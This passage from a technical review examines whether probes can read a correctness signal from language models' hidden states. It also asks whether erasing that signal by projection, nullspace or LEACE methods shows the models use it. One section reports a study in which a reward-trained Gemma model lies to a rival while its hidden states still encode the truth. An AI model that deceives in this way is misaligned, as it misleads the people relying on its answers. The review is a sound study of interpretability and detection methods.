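| One inner layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one was much better at memorising arbitrary labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with such labels looks nothing like natural language, and that its best solution is pure memorisation.

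Correctness labels apply to individual attempts, so a control should shuffle them among attempts at the same problem. Each problem keeps its success rate, so difficulty is just as predictable, but the labels no longer match the attempts. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels scores as well as the original, the original was probably detecting features of the problem, not the correctness of each attempt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. It shuffles labels among states at the same position in the chain of thought. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

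Even linear probes need such checks. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs on 100 problems, using hidden states more than a thousand numbers long. With so many more numbers than problems, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, so only its score on new problems is informative.

### A signal that exists before any answer

Before a model writes anything, its hidden states can predict whether its answer will be correct. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, then let the model answer. To get a direction, they took the average hidden state for questions the model got right and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. They scored each question by its position along this direction.

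They fitted the direction on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and tested it on other datasets. These asked for people's birth years, the countries of cities, Olympic gold medallists, the results of simple calculations and the answers to GSM8K word problems. The AUROCs were:

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Calculations | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
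| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

On TriviaQA, the best classifier using only a numerical summary of the question's text beat the direction for all six models. But the text classifiers transferred less well to questions about birth years and cities, where the direction beat them for every model. This suggests that the direction captures something about the model's knowledge as well as the question's text.

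The trivia direction was close to useless on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may involve different signals. The direction did work on simple calculations, so it doesn't fail on numbers in general. The GSM8K prompts also asked for the final number with no worked steps, and the models got only 11 to 44 per cent right, so the result applies more to mental arithmetic than to written reasoning. A direction fitted on GSM8K itself did carry a signal. Classifiers using it were 65 to 67 per cent accurate, against about 50 per cent for the trivia direction. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, and the researchers suggest that some capture cues specific to their dataset.

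Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions tended to lie further towards the "wrong" end of the direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also represents confidence. This evidence is correlational, and models can refuse for other reasons. In Kazei's main test of Qwen3-1.7B, the model refused 147 questions, all about events after its training cutoff, and never refused obscure questions about earlier events.

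The direction could also reflect how familiar the subject is. Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B got right. A. A. Milne also scored very high, but the model gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The score was fixed before the model answered, so repeated attempts at the same question would all have the same score, and the AUROC within the question would be exactly 0.5.

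This direction can therefore forecast success but cannot check an answer. Deleting it might affect whether the model attempts a question or abstains, but would not test whether the model notices a mistake in its reasoning. The forecast may also persist in later hidden states, where a probe could detect it instead of a judgement about the current answer. Kirin checked for this by adding the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the baseline. The first 48 tokens of reasoning still improved the AUROC by 0.049 (95 per cent interval 0.008 to 0.089).

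### When is a direction worth ablating?

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, describes a way to exclude such forecasts when fitting the direction. The method subtracts each problem's average hidden state from the hidden state of every attempt at that problem, which removes anything the attempts share. It then takes the difference between the averages for successful and failed attempts.

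A direction fitted in this way is worth ablating as a test of self-monitoring if it meets these conditions:

1. It separates right from wrong attempts at the same problem, on problems absent from its training, with enough mixed cases to rule out chance.
2. It still does so when the attempts are of similar length and reach an answer at a similar point.
3. It clearly outperforms directions fitted after shuffling the labels within each problem.
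4. It predicts more than surface cues in the text do. If a strong text reader matches it, researchers should find out which cues the reader uses and hold them fixed.
5. It works on the kind of task, and at the stage of reasoning, that the ablation will test.

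## Does deleting a probe's direction delete the information?

Deleting a probe's direction usually does not delete the information. Even if the direction meets every condition above and a researcher removes it completely from the running model, a new probe may still read the same information from what is left.

Researchers have answered this question for other kinds of information, such as nested brackets, parts of speech and the truth of factual statements. None of these studies examined a model's assessment of its own answers. They can inform how to run an ablation test of a correctness signal, but they don't show what the result would be.

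### Projecting out a direction

Let w be a vector of length one, such as a linear probe's direction. The product h · w is the component of the hidden state h along w. The basic edit subtracts a multiple of that component:

h′ = h − α(h · w)w

Suppose h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then h · w = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the result depends on α:

| α | New hidden state | Component along w |
|---|---|---|
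| 0 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |
| 8 | (−7.6, −11.8) | −14 |

Subtracting α times the component h · w leaves (1 − α)(h · w), which is ablation only when α = 1. For any other α, dividing the new component by 1 − α recovers the old one, so the edit destroys no information. With α = 2, a hidden state on the "correct" side ends up equally far on the "wrong" side. With α = 8, it ends up seven times as far on the "wrong" side, perhaps well outside the range the model normally produces. This is strong steering, so a collapse in accuracy would not be evidence that the model needed the information.

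With α = 1, every hidden state has a component of zero along w, so the original probe gives every answer the same score. Other probes may still give answers different scores, because the hidden state has thousands of dimensions and has lost only one.

### How a second copy survives

Jiang gives an example in which a model stores a yes-or-no property y twice, so that h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first number, ablation leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second number.

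The effect of the deletion depends on which copy the model uses. If later layers read the first number, performance collapses even though y is still available, but if they read the second, performance doesn't change. The model may need y in both cases, so neither result shows whether it does. A researcher who deleted one copy of a correctness signal and saw no effect could easily conclude that the model doesn't need the signal, when it was still using the other copy.

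To find out how often this happens, Jiang trained small models from scratch on three tasks:

- **Parity.** The model reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **S3.** Each token is one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the model tracks which of the six possible arrangements results.
- **Dyck-2.** The model reads two kinds of brackets and tracks how many are open, up to ten.

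The five architectures were a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which update a compact running state as they process input. Each model had four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. Four training runs for each combination of task and architecture produced 60 models.

Jiang trained a probe on each model to read the quantity the model was tracking, deleted the probe's direction, and then ran a refit check by training a new probe on the edited hidden states. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion for the transformer on Dyck-2, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of the 60 models, and only one of the two exceptions differed substantially. A probe that chooses between several answers has several directions, but deleting all of them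 at once did not remove the information either.

On Dyck-2, deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third. On Parity and S3, the reduction was between 0 and 4.9 per cent, according to the main text. The models need the parity because they have to output it, but anyone who skipped the refit check would have concluded from these results that they need the bracket depth and hardly need the parity.

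The figures for Parity are not entirely consistent. An appendix gives average losses of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer after deleting a single direction. Whichever figures are right, the refit check means we can't tell from the size of the loss whether the models needed the parity.

### Deleting directions until no linear probe works

If one deletion is too few, the obvious remedy is to repeat it. Ravfogel and colleagues set out a procedure for this, called iterative nullspace projection, in *Null It Out* (2020). They wanted to strip protected attributes, such as gender, from a model's representations. It works as follows:

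1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Project the hidden states onto the classifier's nullspace, which contains every vector that the classifier ignores. For a yes-or-no property, this is the ablation above with α = 1.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states, and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than chance.
5. Multiply the projections together, so that a single matrix P performs all the deletions: h′ = Ph.

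In Jiang's example, the first round turns (y, y) into (0, y), and the second turns that into (0, 0). Each projection changes the distances between hidden states as little as possible for a deletion of its kind, but the changes add up over many rounds.

Because of the stopping rule, success means only that linear classifiers of the kind used can no longer predict the property from that layer, at least on data like the training data. A nonlinear classifier might still predict it. A later layer might also recompute the property from other information in the hidden states, just as a model could recompute a deleted sum from the original numbers.

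In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues used this procedure to erase properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model. They then passed the edited states to the layer that predicts words and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it.

Jiang ran the same kind of test on the small models, with a limit of 100 deleted directions. For comparison, Jiang also deleted an equal number of random directions. The loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappears. On Parity, where chance is 50 per cent, a model that falls from 100 to 55 per cent has lost 45 of its 50 points, or 0.9. These are the averages for Parity and S3:

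| Task | Model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Loss | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96* | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100* | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100* | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| S3 | Transformer | 96* | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
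| S3 | Mamba | 97* | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| S3 | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| S3 | LSTM | 100* | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| S3 | GRU | 100* | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

An asterisk means that the procedure hit the limit before a new probe's accuracy fell to chance, which is 0.5 on Parity and about 0.167 on S3.

In nine of the ten rows, the accuracy loss is between 0.78 and 0.98, while deleting random directions causes a loss of at most 0.039. Jiang concludes that the models need these representations, and that deleting one direction had little effect because of the method. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first needs some qualification because seven of the ten erasures were incomplete. After the LSTM lost 0.965 of its accuracy on Parity, a new probe could still read the parity 86 per cent of the time. As in the two-number example, this shows that the LSTM relied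 on the deleted directions, but not that it would have failed without the information, since much of it was still there. Mamba-2 gives the clearest evidence for the first conclusion, because its erasures left new probes close to chance on both tasks and it lost nearly all its accuracy.

Large losses are also what we should expect here, because the probes decoded the answer that the model had to give. In eight of the ten rows, Jiang deleted that answer from the last layer, where the model has little left to do except turn the hidden state into an output. The experiment is therefore a good check that subspace erasure can detect a dependence that must exist. A correctness signal is a harder case, because a model can answer 327 + 471 without ever outputting a judgement of its answer.

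In one training run of Mamba on Parity, deleting 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, almost exactly chance, but the model's accuracy didn't fall at all. This was the only run in which a completed erasure had no effect on accuracy. Because the model's task is to output the parity, it is more plausible that its final steps recovered the parity from something the linear probe missed than that the model didn't use it. A null result after a successful linear erasure is much better evidence that a model doesn't use a signal than a null result after deleting one direction, but this run suggests that it can still be misleading.

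### The cost of deleting too much

Erasing a property more thoroughly also deletes more of the other information. On Dyck-2, the procedure always reached 100 of the 128 dimensions, and deleting 100 random directions lowered the models' accuracy by between 0.31 and 0.64. Jiang therefore compared the models after 32 deletions. The transformer's accuracy fell by 0.83 when the probe's directions were deleted and by 0.04 when random ones were. The LSTM's fell by 0.57 and 0.28, which is weaker evidence that it needed the bracket depth in particular.

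The problem grows with the size of the hidden state. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models with 768-number hidden states, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, and raised the limit to 256 directions. On Parity, the models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their accuracy, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random directions. But only 4 of the 16 runs across Parity and Dyck-2 reached chance. The pretrained models seem to store the same quantity in many more places than the small ones do. Researchers have found correctness signals in still larger language models, whose hidden states have several thousand numbers.

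Researchers often pick the layer where the probe is most accurate, but in Jiang's pretrained models, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage on Dyck-2 in a different layer. For Mamba-130M, the probe peaked at 99 per cent accuracy in the last layer, where the deletion reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 0.7 per cent. Four layers earlier, it reduced that accuracy by 46 per cent. Because each deletion removed only one direction, these results measure how fragile each layer is, not whether the model needs the information. Still, a test confined to the probe's best layer could miss a layer where the deletion does much more damage.

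### Erasing with fewer directions

Iterative nullspace projection takes many rounds partly because it chooses its directions badly. A classifier needs only one good way to tell the classes apart and has no reason to find all of them. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes a more direct choice, called Mean Projection. It takes the average hidden state of each class and deletes the direction that joins the two averages:

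w = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

In the two-number example, the averages are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so w points along the diagonal. Projecting out w turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which removes both copies in one step. In experiments on gender, a single Mean Projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. It also disturbed the rest of the space less, measured by how often the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words changed. One weakness is that a few extreme hidden states can shift the averages.

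Jiang deleted the directions of trained classifiers, so the refit checks don't show that deleting one direction always fails. Some correctness directions, including the one that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted to trivia questions, are differences between class averages. If the experimenter fits such a direction on the same layer, position and kind of task, deleting it could erase much more of the signal than deleting a classifier's direction, but only a refit check can show whether it does.

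LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, takes the idea further. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a formula that gives the edit directly, with no rounds of training:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state. W rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated, P projects onto the directions in which the rescaled states vary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. After the edit, all classes have exactly the same average on the data used to fit it. A linear classifier trained in the usual way, such as by logistic regression, can then do no better on that data than one that ignores the hidden state and predicts the overall frequency of each class. Mean Projection also makes the class averages equal when there are two classes. LEACE can handle more than two, and of all the linear edits that make the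 averages equal (including those that also shift every state by a constant), it changes the hidden states least on average.

LEACE is attractive for an ablation test because its smaller edit does less unrelated damage. Its guarantee that no linear probe can recover the deleted information applies only to the data used to fit it, so a researcher still has to train new probes on fresh examples. Like the other linear methods, it can also leave information that a nonlinear probe could recover.

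### Information that linear methods cannot see

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the property of interest is whether they match. The matching states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which average (0, 0). The mismatched states are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which also average (0, 0). Because the averages are equal, logistic regression does no better than chance, and LEACE leaves the states unchanged. But the product of a and b is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and the nonlinear parts of a language model can compute functions of this kind.

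Correctness may well take this form. Sun and colleagues' detectors, for example, used the mismatch between two digits. An experimenter could erase every linear trace of "this answer is wrong" while leaving both digits intact, and a later layer could still compare the digits.

Some methods target nonlinear information directly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a small neural network as the probe and uses its gradient to move each hidden state towards the surface on which the probe is undecided. The loss that drives this is

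L = ½(log p − log(1 − p))²

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the property's true value. The loss is zero at p = 0.5 and grows as the probe becomes more certain, so the states that reveal most move furthest. Unlike repeated linear projection, the method does not reduce the number of dimensions that the hidden states span.

Blocking one nonlinear probe does not block them all. Jiang cites 2022 work by Ravfogel and colleagues, who erased a property so that one nonlinear classifier could not detect it, but found that the protection did not carry over to another. No method currently guarantees protection against all nonlinear probes, so testing more of them can show only that those particular probes fail.

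Jiang compared the linear probes with a two-layer network, which gained at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers of interest. This comparison could not have revealed a spare nonlinear copy of the answer, because the linear probes were already over 99 per cent accurate on the unedited states and left the network almost no room to improve. It would be more useful to train the network after the linear erasure, when a surviving nonlinear copy would give it an advantage over a linear probe.

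### Damage through a dormant pathway

An ablation can mislead if copies of the information survive it. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described the opposite failure in activation patching, an illusion in which an edit takes effect through a normally inactive pathway.

A tiny network shows how it arises. Suppose that an input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and that the output is twice the second number plus the third, so it is always x. The output comes entirely from the third number. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would affect it if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so that pathway is dormant.

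The direction w = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the unread number with the dormant one. A probe along w reads x perfectly, because the first number contains it. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on x = 3 and patches in the component along w from a run on x = 5. The hidden state changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output changes from 3 to 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This makes it look as though the network stores x along w, although the third number never changed.

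Ablation produces the same illusion. Projecting out w turns (3, 0, 3) into (1.5, −1.5, 3), and the output falls to 2 × (−1.5) + 3 = 0. The edit activates a previously silent pathway that cancels the real answer, which makes the network falsely appear to depend on w. Ablating random directions for comparison would be a poor safeguard in a large hidden state, because they would rarely overlap much with the dormant number. A refit check would catch the problem, because a new probe could still read x from the third number.

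### When the probe and the model use different features

Two experiments on larger models show that a probe's direction can match only loosely what the model uses. In the feature-deletion experiment described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely. Projecting out the truth probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, although deleting features that mattered only to the probe had little effect.

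Most of that effect came from a few features. Deleting 16 features that were important to both the probe and the model had two-thirds of the effect of deleting the direction, while deleting the 16 features best aligned with the probe had just over a third. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, because the well-aligned features made up 13.9 per cent of the hidden state's length and the features important to both made up only 5.7 per cent. Alignment was a poor measure of importance because it depends only on the probe's weights and ignores whether a feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score on real statements, deleting them changed 17.6 per cent of the answers.

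Deleting the shared features also shifted answers mostly towards "false". In a check on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features supplied evidence for "true", so removing them made the model more likely to answer "false". Ablating a correctness direction could have a similar side effect. Setting the signal to zero for every answer might make the model treat all its answers as doubtful, or none of them, and so check its work more or less often overall. To distinguish this shift from a loss of information, a researcher would have to test whether the model still treated its right and wrong answers differently.

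In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu studied a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training with rewards, one version of Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on both kinds of trial could still read the true bit from the last layer's hidden states on rival trials, with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on the same hidden states, which on its own might suggest that the model had replaced the truth with a lie.

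The first probe failed because the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same on ally trials, so the training data didn't determine which of the two the probe would read. On rival trials they are opposites, so a score with an AUROC of a for one has an AUROC of 1 − a for the other. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and they were more varied, so either difference could have contributed to the size of its advantage. But its success shows that the bit was still readable.

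Correctness probes can have the same ambiguity. Jayabahu cites work by Lu (2026) on probes that might detect either whether an answer is correct or whether the model judges it correct. The two usually agree, so only cases where they conflict can distinguish them. The model's judgement is arguably the more relevant target for an ablation test of self-monitoring, because the model would act on that judgement even when it is mistaken.

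Jayabahu steered a version of Gemma that was instructed, but not trained, to lie. The steering was along each probe's direction at layer 32, and the results are for rival trials in which the true bit was 1. Steering along the first probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16 and 93 per cent. The second probe read the truth far more reliably, but steering along its direction moved the share only between 37 and 52 per cent. Even the larger effect doesn't establish that the model was using the truth, because the same push on every trial could favour one answer regardless of the truth.

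Ablation did not settle whether the reward-trained model needs the bit. Deleting one direction left the model's answers unchanged, but a new probe could still read the bit with an AUROC of 1.000. Jayabahu then used iterative nullspace projection to delete up to eight directions. Because a probe can score slightly above chance by luck, the baseline was the score that probes reached on shuffled labels, about 0.58 at layer 32.

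| Directions deleted | New probe's AUROC, layer 24 | New probe's AUROC, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

The scores at layer 32 came close to the benchmark but never fell below it, and at both layers the bit was more readable after eight deletions than after four. The model told allies the truth at least 99.8 per cent of the time throughout. Without the refit check, this would have looked like strong evidence that the model does not use the bit, even though it needs the bit to play the game. Copying the entire hidden state from an ally trial into a rival trial flipped the model's answers, so the hidden state does matter, but that edit transfers the bit, the speaker's role and the intended answer together.

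## What happens to accuracy when correctness directions are removed or pushed?

The most direct test would erase the correctness signal while a model works through long problems, confirm with fresh probes that it is gone, and compare the model's accuracy with an unedited run. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. Existing experiments delete a single direction, push hidden states along one, or set a small share of the numbers in the hidden state to zero. Accuracy fell enormously in one experiment but changed little in most, and two papers concluded that the models don't use the information that the probes detect.

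### Deleting the error direction

Yuan and colleagues ran an ablation as part of their steering experiment, though they don't present it as one. They edited the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B along the direction of their error probe while the models solved MATH problems. They used the projection formula given earlier, in which α = 1 deletes the direction.

| α | Component along the error direction | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
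|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Halved | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | Deleted | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | Reversed | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | Reversed, four times as large | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | Reversed, seven times as large | 47% | 64% |

After the deletion, accuracy was 2 points higher for the 3B model and 1 point higher for the 7B model. If either model had relied on this direction to solve the problems, its accuracy should have fallen.

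The rows for α = 2 and α = 5 are arguably better evidence than the deletion itself. An α above 1 reverses the order of the hidden states along the direction, so the solutions that looked most likely wrong now look most likely right. A later layer that read the direction would get systematically false information, yet accuracy did not fall in either model. These rows are a poor test of whether steering can help, because the edit reverses the order of the hidden states instead of pushing them all equally towards "correct".

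These results concern only one direction, and the models could still have used a correctness signal in several ways. Yuan and colleagues do not report refitting the probe after the removal, so a second copy of the information may have survived. Even a complete erasure can be short-lived if it covers only one layer. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a new linear probe explained none of a property's variation after LEACE removed it, compared with 90 per cent before. One attention step later, the property was nearly as readable as it was without the erasure.

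It is also unclear whether the edit removed the probe's direction. Yuan and colleagues rescaled every number in the hidden state to have the same spread before training the probe, but their published steering code applies the probe's weights to hidden states that haven't been rescaled. Suppose one number usually varies by 10 and another by 0.1, and the probe gives them equal weight after rescaling. In the original units, the second number's weight is 100 times the first's, so the probe's direction is about 44 degrees away from the equal-weight direction that the code would delete. The published code is a simplified version of what they ran, so the full version may have converted the weights to the original units.

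The test could also easily miss a signal that works by triggering rechecks, because the prompt asked for numbered steps followed by an answer, which gives a model little opportunity to go back and check. Yuan and colleagues don't state how many problems they used for steering. With 100 problems, the change in the 3B model would be two answers.

### Selection, retries and patching

The other three interventions by Yuan and colleagues mostly test whether acting on the correctness signal can change accuracy, rather than whether the model needs the signal to reason well. In one, they had the model write several solutions to each problem and chose the one with the lowest error score from the probe. The table compares this method with a random choice, a majority vote over the final answers, and an ideal selector that always picks a correct solution if there is one.

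| How the answer was chosen | 3B, from 3 | 3B, from 8 | 3B, from 12 | 7B, from 3 | 7B, from 8 | 7B, from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59% | 60% | 56% | 71% | 70% | 72% |
| Probe | 58% | 63% | 62% | 71% | 73% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 63% | 67% | 75% | 71% | 76% | 75% |
| Ideal selector | 73% | 84% | 88% | 84% | 91% | 91% |

The probe did little better than chance and usually worse than a majority vote. This fits the probe's much weaker signal when it compared solutions to the same problem. The experiment therefore shows a limit of the probe, but it can't show whether the model uses the hidden states, because nobody edited them.

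In the self-correction experiment, Yuan and colleagues asked the models to review their solutions and fix any errors. Doing this after every solution lowered accuracy from 60 to 57 per cent for the 3B model and from 70 to 67 per cent for the 7B model. Using the probe to choose between the first and second attempts returned accuracy to its original level. They also tried a perfect trigger, requesting a revision only when the answer was wrong, which raised accuracy by just 1 point.

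The perfect trigger told the 3B model to review exactly the problems it had got wrong, which were 40 per cent of the total. The model repaired about one in forty of these. No correctness signal could have done much better with this procedure. The limiting factor was the models' inability to repair a solution, so the result would have been much the same whether or not they had and used an internal correctness signal.

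Yuan and colleagues regard activation patching as their strongest causal test. They chose problems that a model solved only sometimes, and mixed hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 52 per cent when 30 per cent of the mixture came from the correct solution, and to zero when half did. At the same two proportions, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 33 per cent to 20 per cent and 7 per cent.

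Replacing the hidden states entirely reduced accuracy less than mixing them half-and-half. With full replacement, the 3B model scored 35 per cent and the 7B model scored its original 33 per cent. If the correctness signal were responsible for these changes, full replacement should have had the larger effect. A simpler explanation is that two solutions to the same problem use different words at the same position. One may be in the middle of an equation where the other is starting a sentence, so the average of their hidden states may not correspond to any sensible text.

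Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse to incompatible states, so it is odd to count it as evidence about the error signal in particular. Patching replaced the grammar, the numbers and the solution plan along with that signal. Mixing the hidden states of two sentences would presumably ruin their grammar too, but that wouldn't show that the model makes no use of grammatical information.

The patching test also seems to have been very small. Yuan and colleagues don't give the number of problems, but the rounded percentages are consistent with as few as 23 problems for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B. On the same problems, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. If there were 15 problems, that would be two more correct answers, too few to support a claim either way.

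"Hard to exploit with these four methods" would describe the results better than "diagnostic, not causal". Only the α = 1 row and the two reversals are relevant to whether the models need the signal, and they provide modest evidence that final accuracy does not depend on this one direction.

### A signal described as epiphenomenal

Usama and Chang (2026) make a similar claim about many more models in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They studied 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage). They mainly asked whether different models represent problems in similar ways. They also tested whether the models share information about correctness and whether that information affects their answers.

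Linear probes trained to predict from one model's hidden states whether its answers are correct were 66 per cent accurate on average when applied to another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would be 62.9 per cent accurate, so the gain was about 3 points, although the probes beat that baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models. Probes trained on shuffled labels were 55 per cent accurate.

For the second part, they deleted what they call the correctness subspace, and only 1.5 per cent of answers changed. They conclude that correctness is epiphenomenal, a by-product with no effect on what the model does.

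The 1.5 per cent comes from the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved. That makes 70 original answers, so a single changed answer would be 1.4 per cent of the total. Usama and Chang acknowledged this limit and ran a larger test on problems that at least ten of the models had solved. They tested eight models on 60 to 100 problems each, and the share of changed answers ranged from 3 to 7 per cent and averaged 5.5.

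That larger figure deserves more attention than it gets. Each model had answered all its selected problems correctly, so any change could only make things worse, and accuracy on these problems fell from 100 per cent to about 94.5. We can't tell whether this drop shows dependence on the correctness signal, because Usama and Chang report no comparison with random directions. They also tested individual attention heads, and zeroing the most damaging one in Qwen2.5-1.5B changed 63 per cent of the answers to 30 problems. They sensibly read this as a measure of the head's general importance, and the effect of the correctness deletion should be interpreted with the same caution.

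It is also unclear what they deleted. They describe the subspace as the top principal components of the probe's weight matrix, but a probe that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" has a weight matrix with a single row, which gives only one direction. They trained probes on several splits of the data and could have stacked those probes' weights to get more directions, but they don't say that they did. Even then, most of the extra directions might reflect chance differences between the splits. So the "full-subspace" ablation may well have removed only one direction, and without refitting the probe after the ablation, there is no reason to think that this removed the correctness information.

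The weak probe also makes the null result hard to interpret. When a probe barely beats a constant guess, deleting its direction removes little identifiable correctness signal, so the effect should be small whether or not the model needs such a signal. A stronger probe fitted within each model might have found a different direction. The null result shows that the models can answer easy questions without the feature this probe found.

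The questions were also deliberately easy ones that most models had solved, and a model has the least need to monitor itself on such problems. The hidden states came from the last token of the input, so this direction, like the one fitted to trivia questions, could be used only to predict success, not to check an answer.

### Directions that do change answers

These null results are informative only if deleting a few directions can substantially affect a large model, and other experiments suggest that it can. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 25 questions that the model answered falsely although its hidden states held the true answer. Deleting the direction of the false answer's token corrected 11 of the 25 answers. Deleting a random direction changed seven outputs but corrected none.

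*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) deleted the direction of an answer token from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On average, 16.7 per cent of the model's answers switched between correct and incorrect. The largest effect across several layers and tasks was 55 per cent, measured at whichever of four deletion strengths changed the answer's probability most.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined models that write a plus sign in place of a minus, or the reverse. Removing the sign direction at five layers together cut the written sign's lead by 7.09 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities), but the written sign still led by more than 7 logits. Removing the direction at 40 randomly chosen sets of five layers cut the lead by 0.29 logits on average.

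These directions represent part of the answer, so deleting them naturally affects what the model writes. A judgement that the answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one, so it would have to affect the answer through a further step, such as a decision to try again. The comparison does show that deletion can alter answers when the direction is close to the output. We shouldn't expect effects as large from deleting a correctness direction, and their absence wouldn't prove that the model doesn't use it.

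### Steering a small model that can backtrack

Most of the tasks so far gave the model little opportunity to change course. Nwadike and colleagues built ChainSearch, a task that involves backtracking. It is based on the numbers round of the television game *Countdown*, where players combine six numbers to reach a target. Each step replaces two numbers with the result of an operation on them, and the model can write a BACK marker to return to an earlier set of numbers.

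In one of the training examples, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The trace runs as follows:

1. Multiply 6 by 75 to get 450, leaving 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450.
2. Go back to the original six numbers.
3. Multiply 10 by 50 to get 500, leaving 3, 6, 10, 75 and 500.
4. Subtract 75 from 500 to reach 425.
5. Declare success and write the solution as (10 × 50) − 75.

Nwadike and colleagues gave each step two labels. The first, reachability, is whether the remaining numbers can still produce the target without backtracking. For example, if only 3 and 450 are left, a target of 425 is unreachable because the possible results are 453, 447, 1,350 and 150. The second, final-answer correctness, is whether the solution at the end of the trace is right. The labels can differ because a model may recover from a dead end, or fail to find the target after a step that left it reachable.

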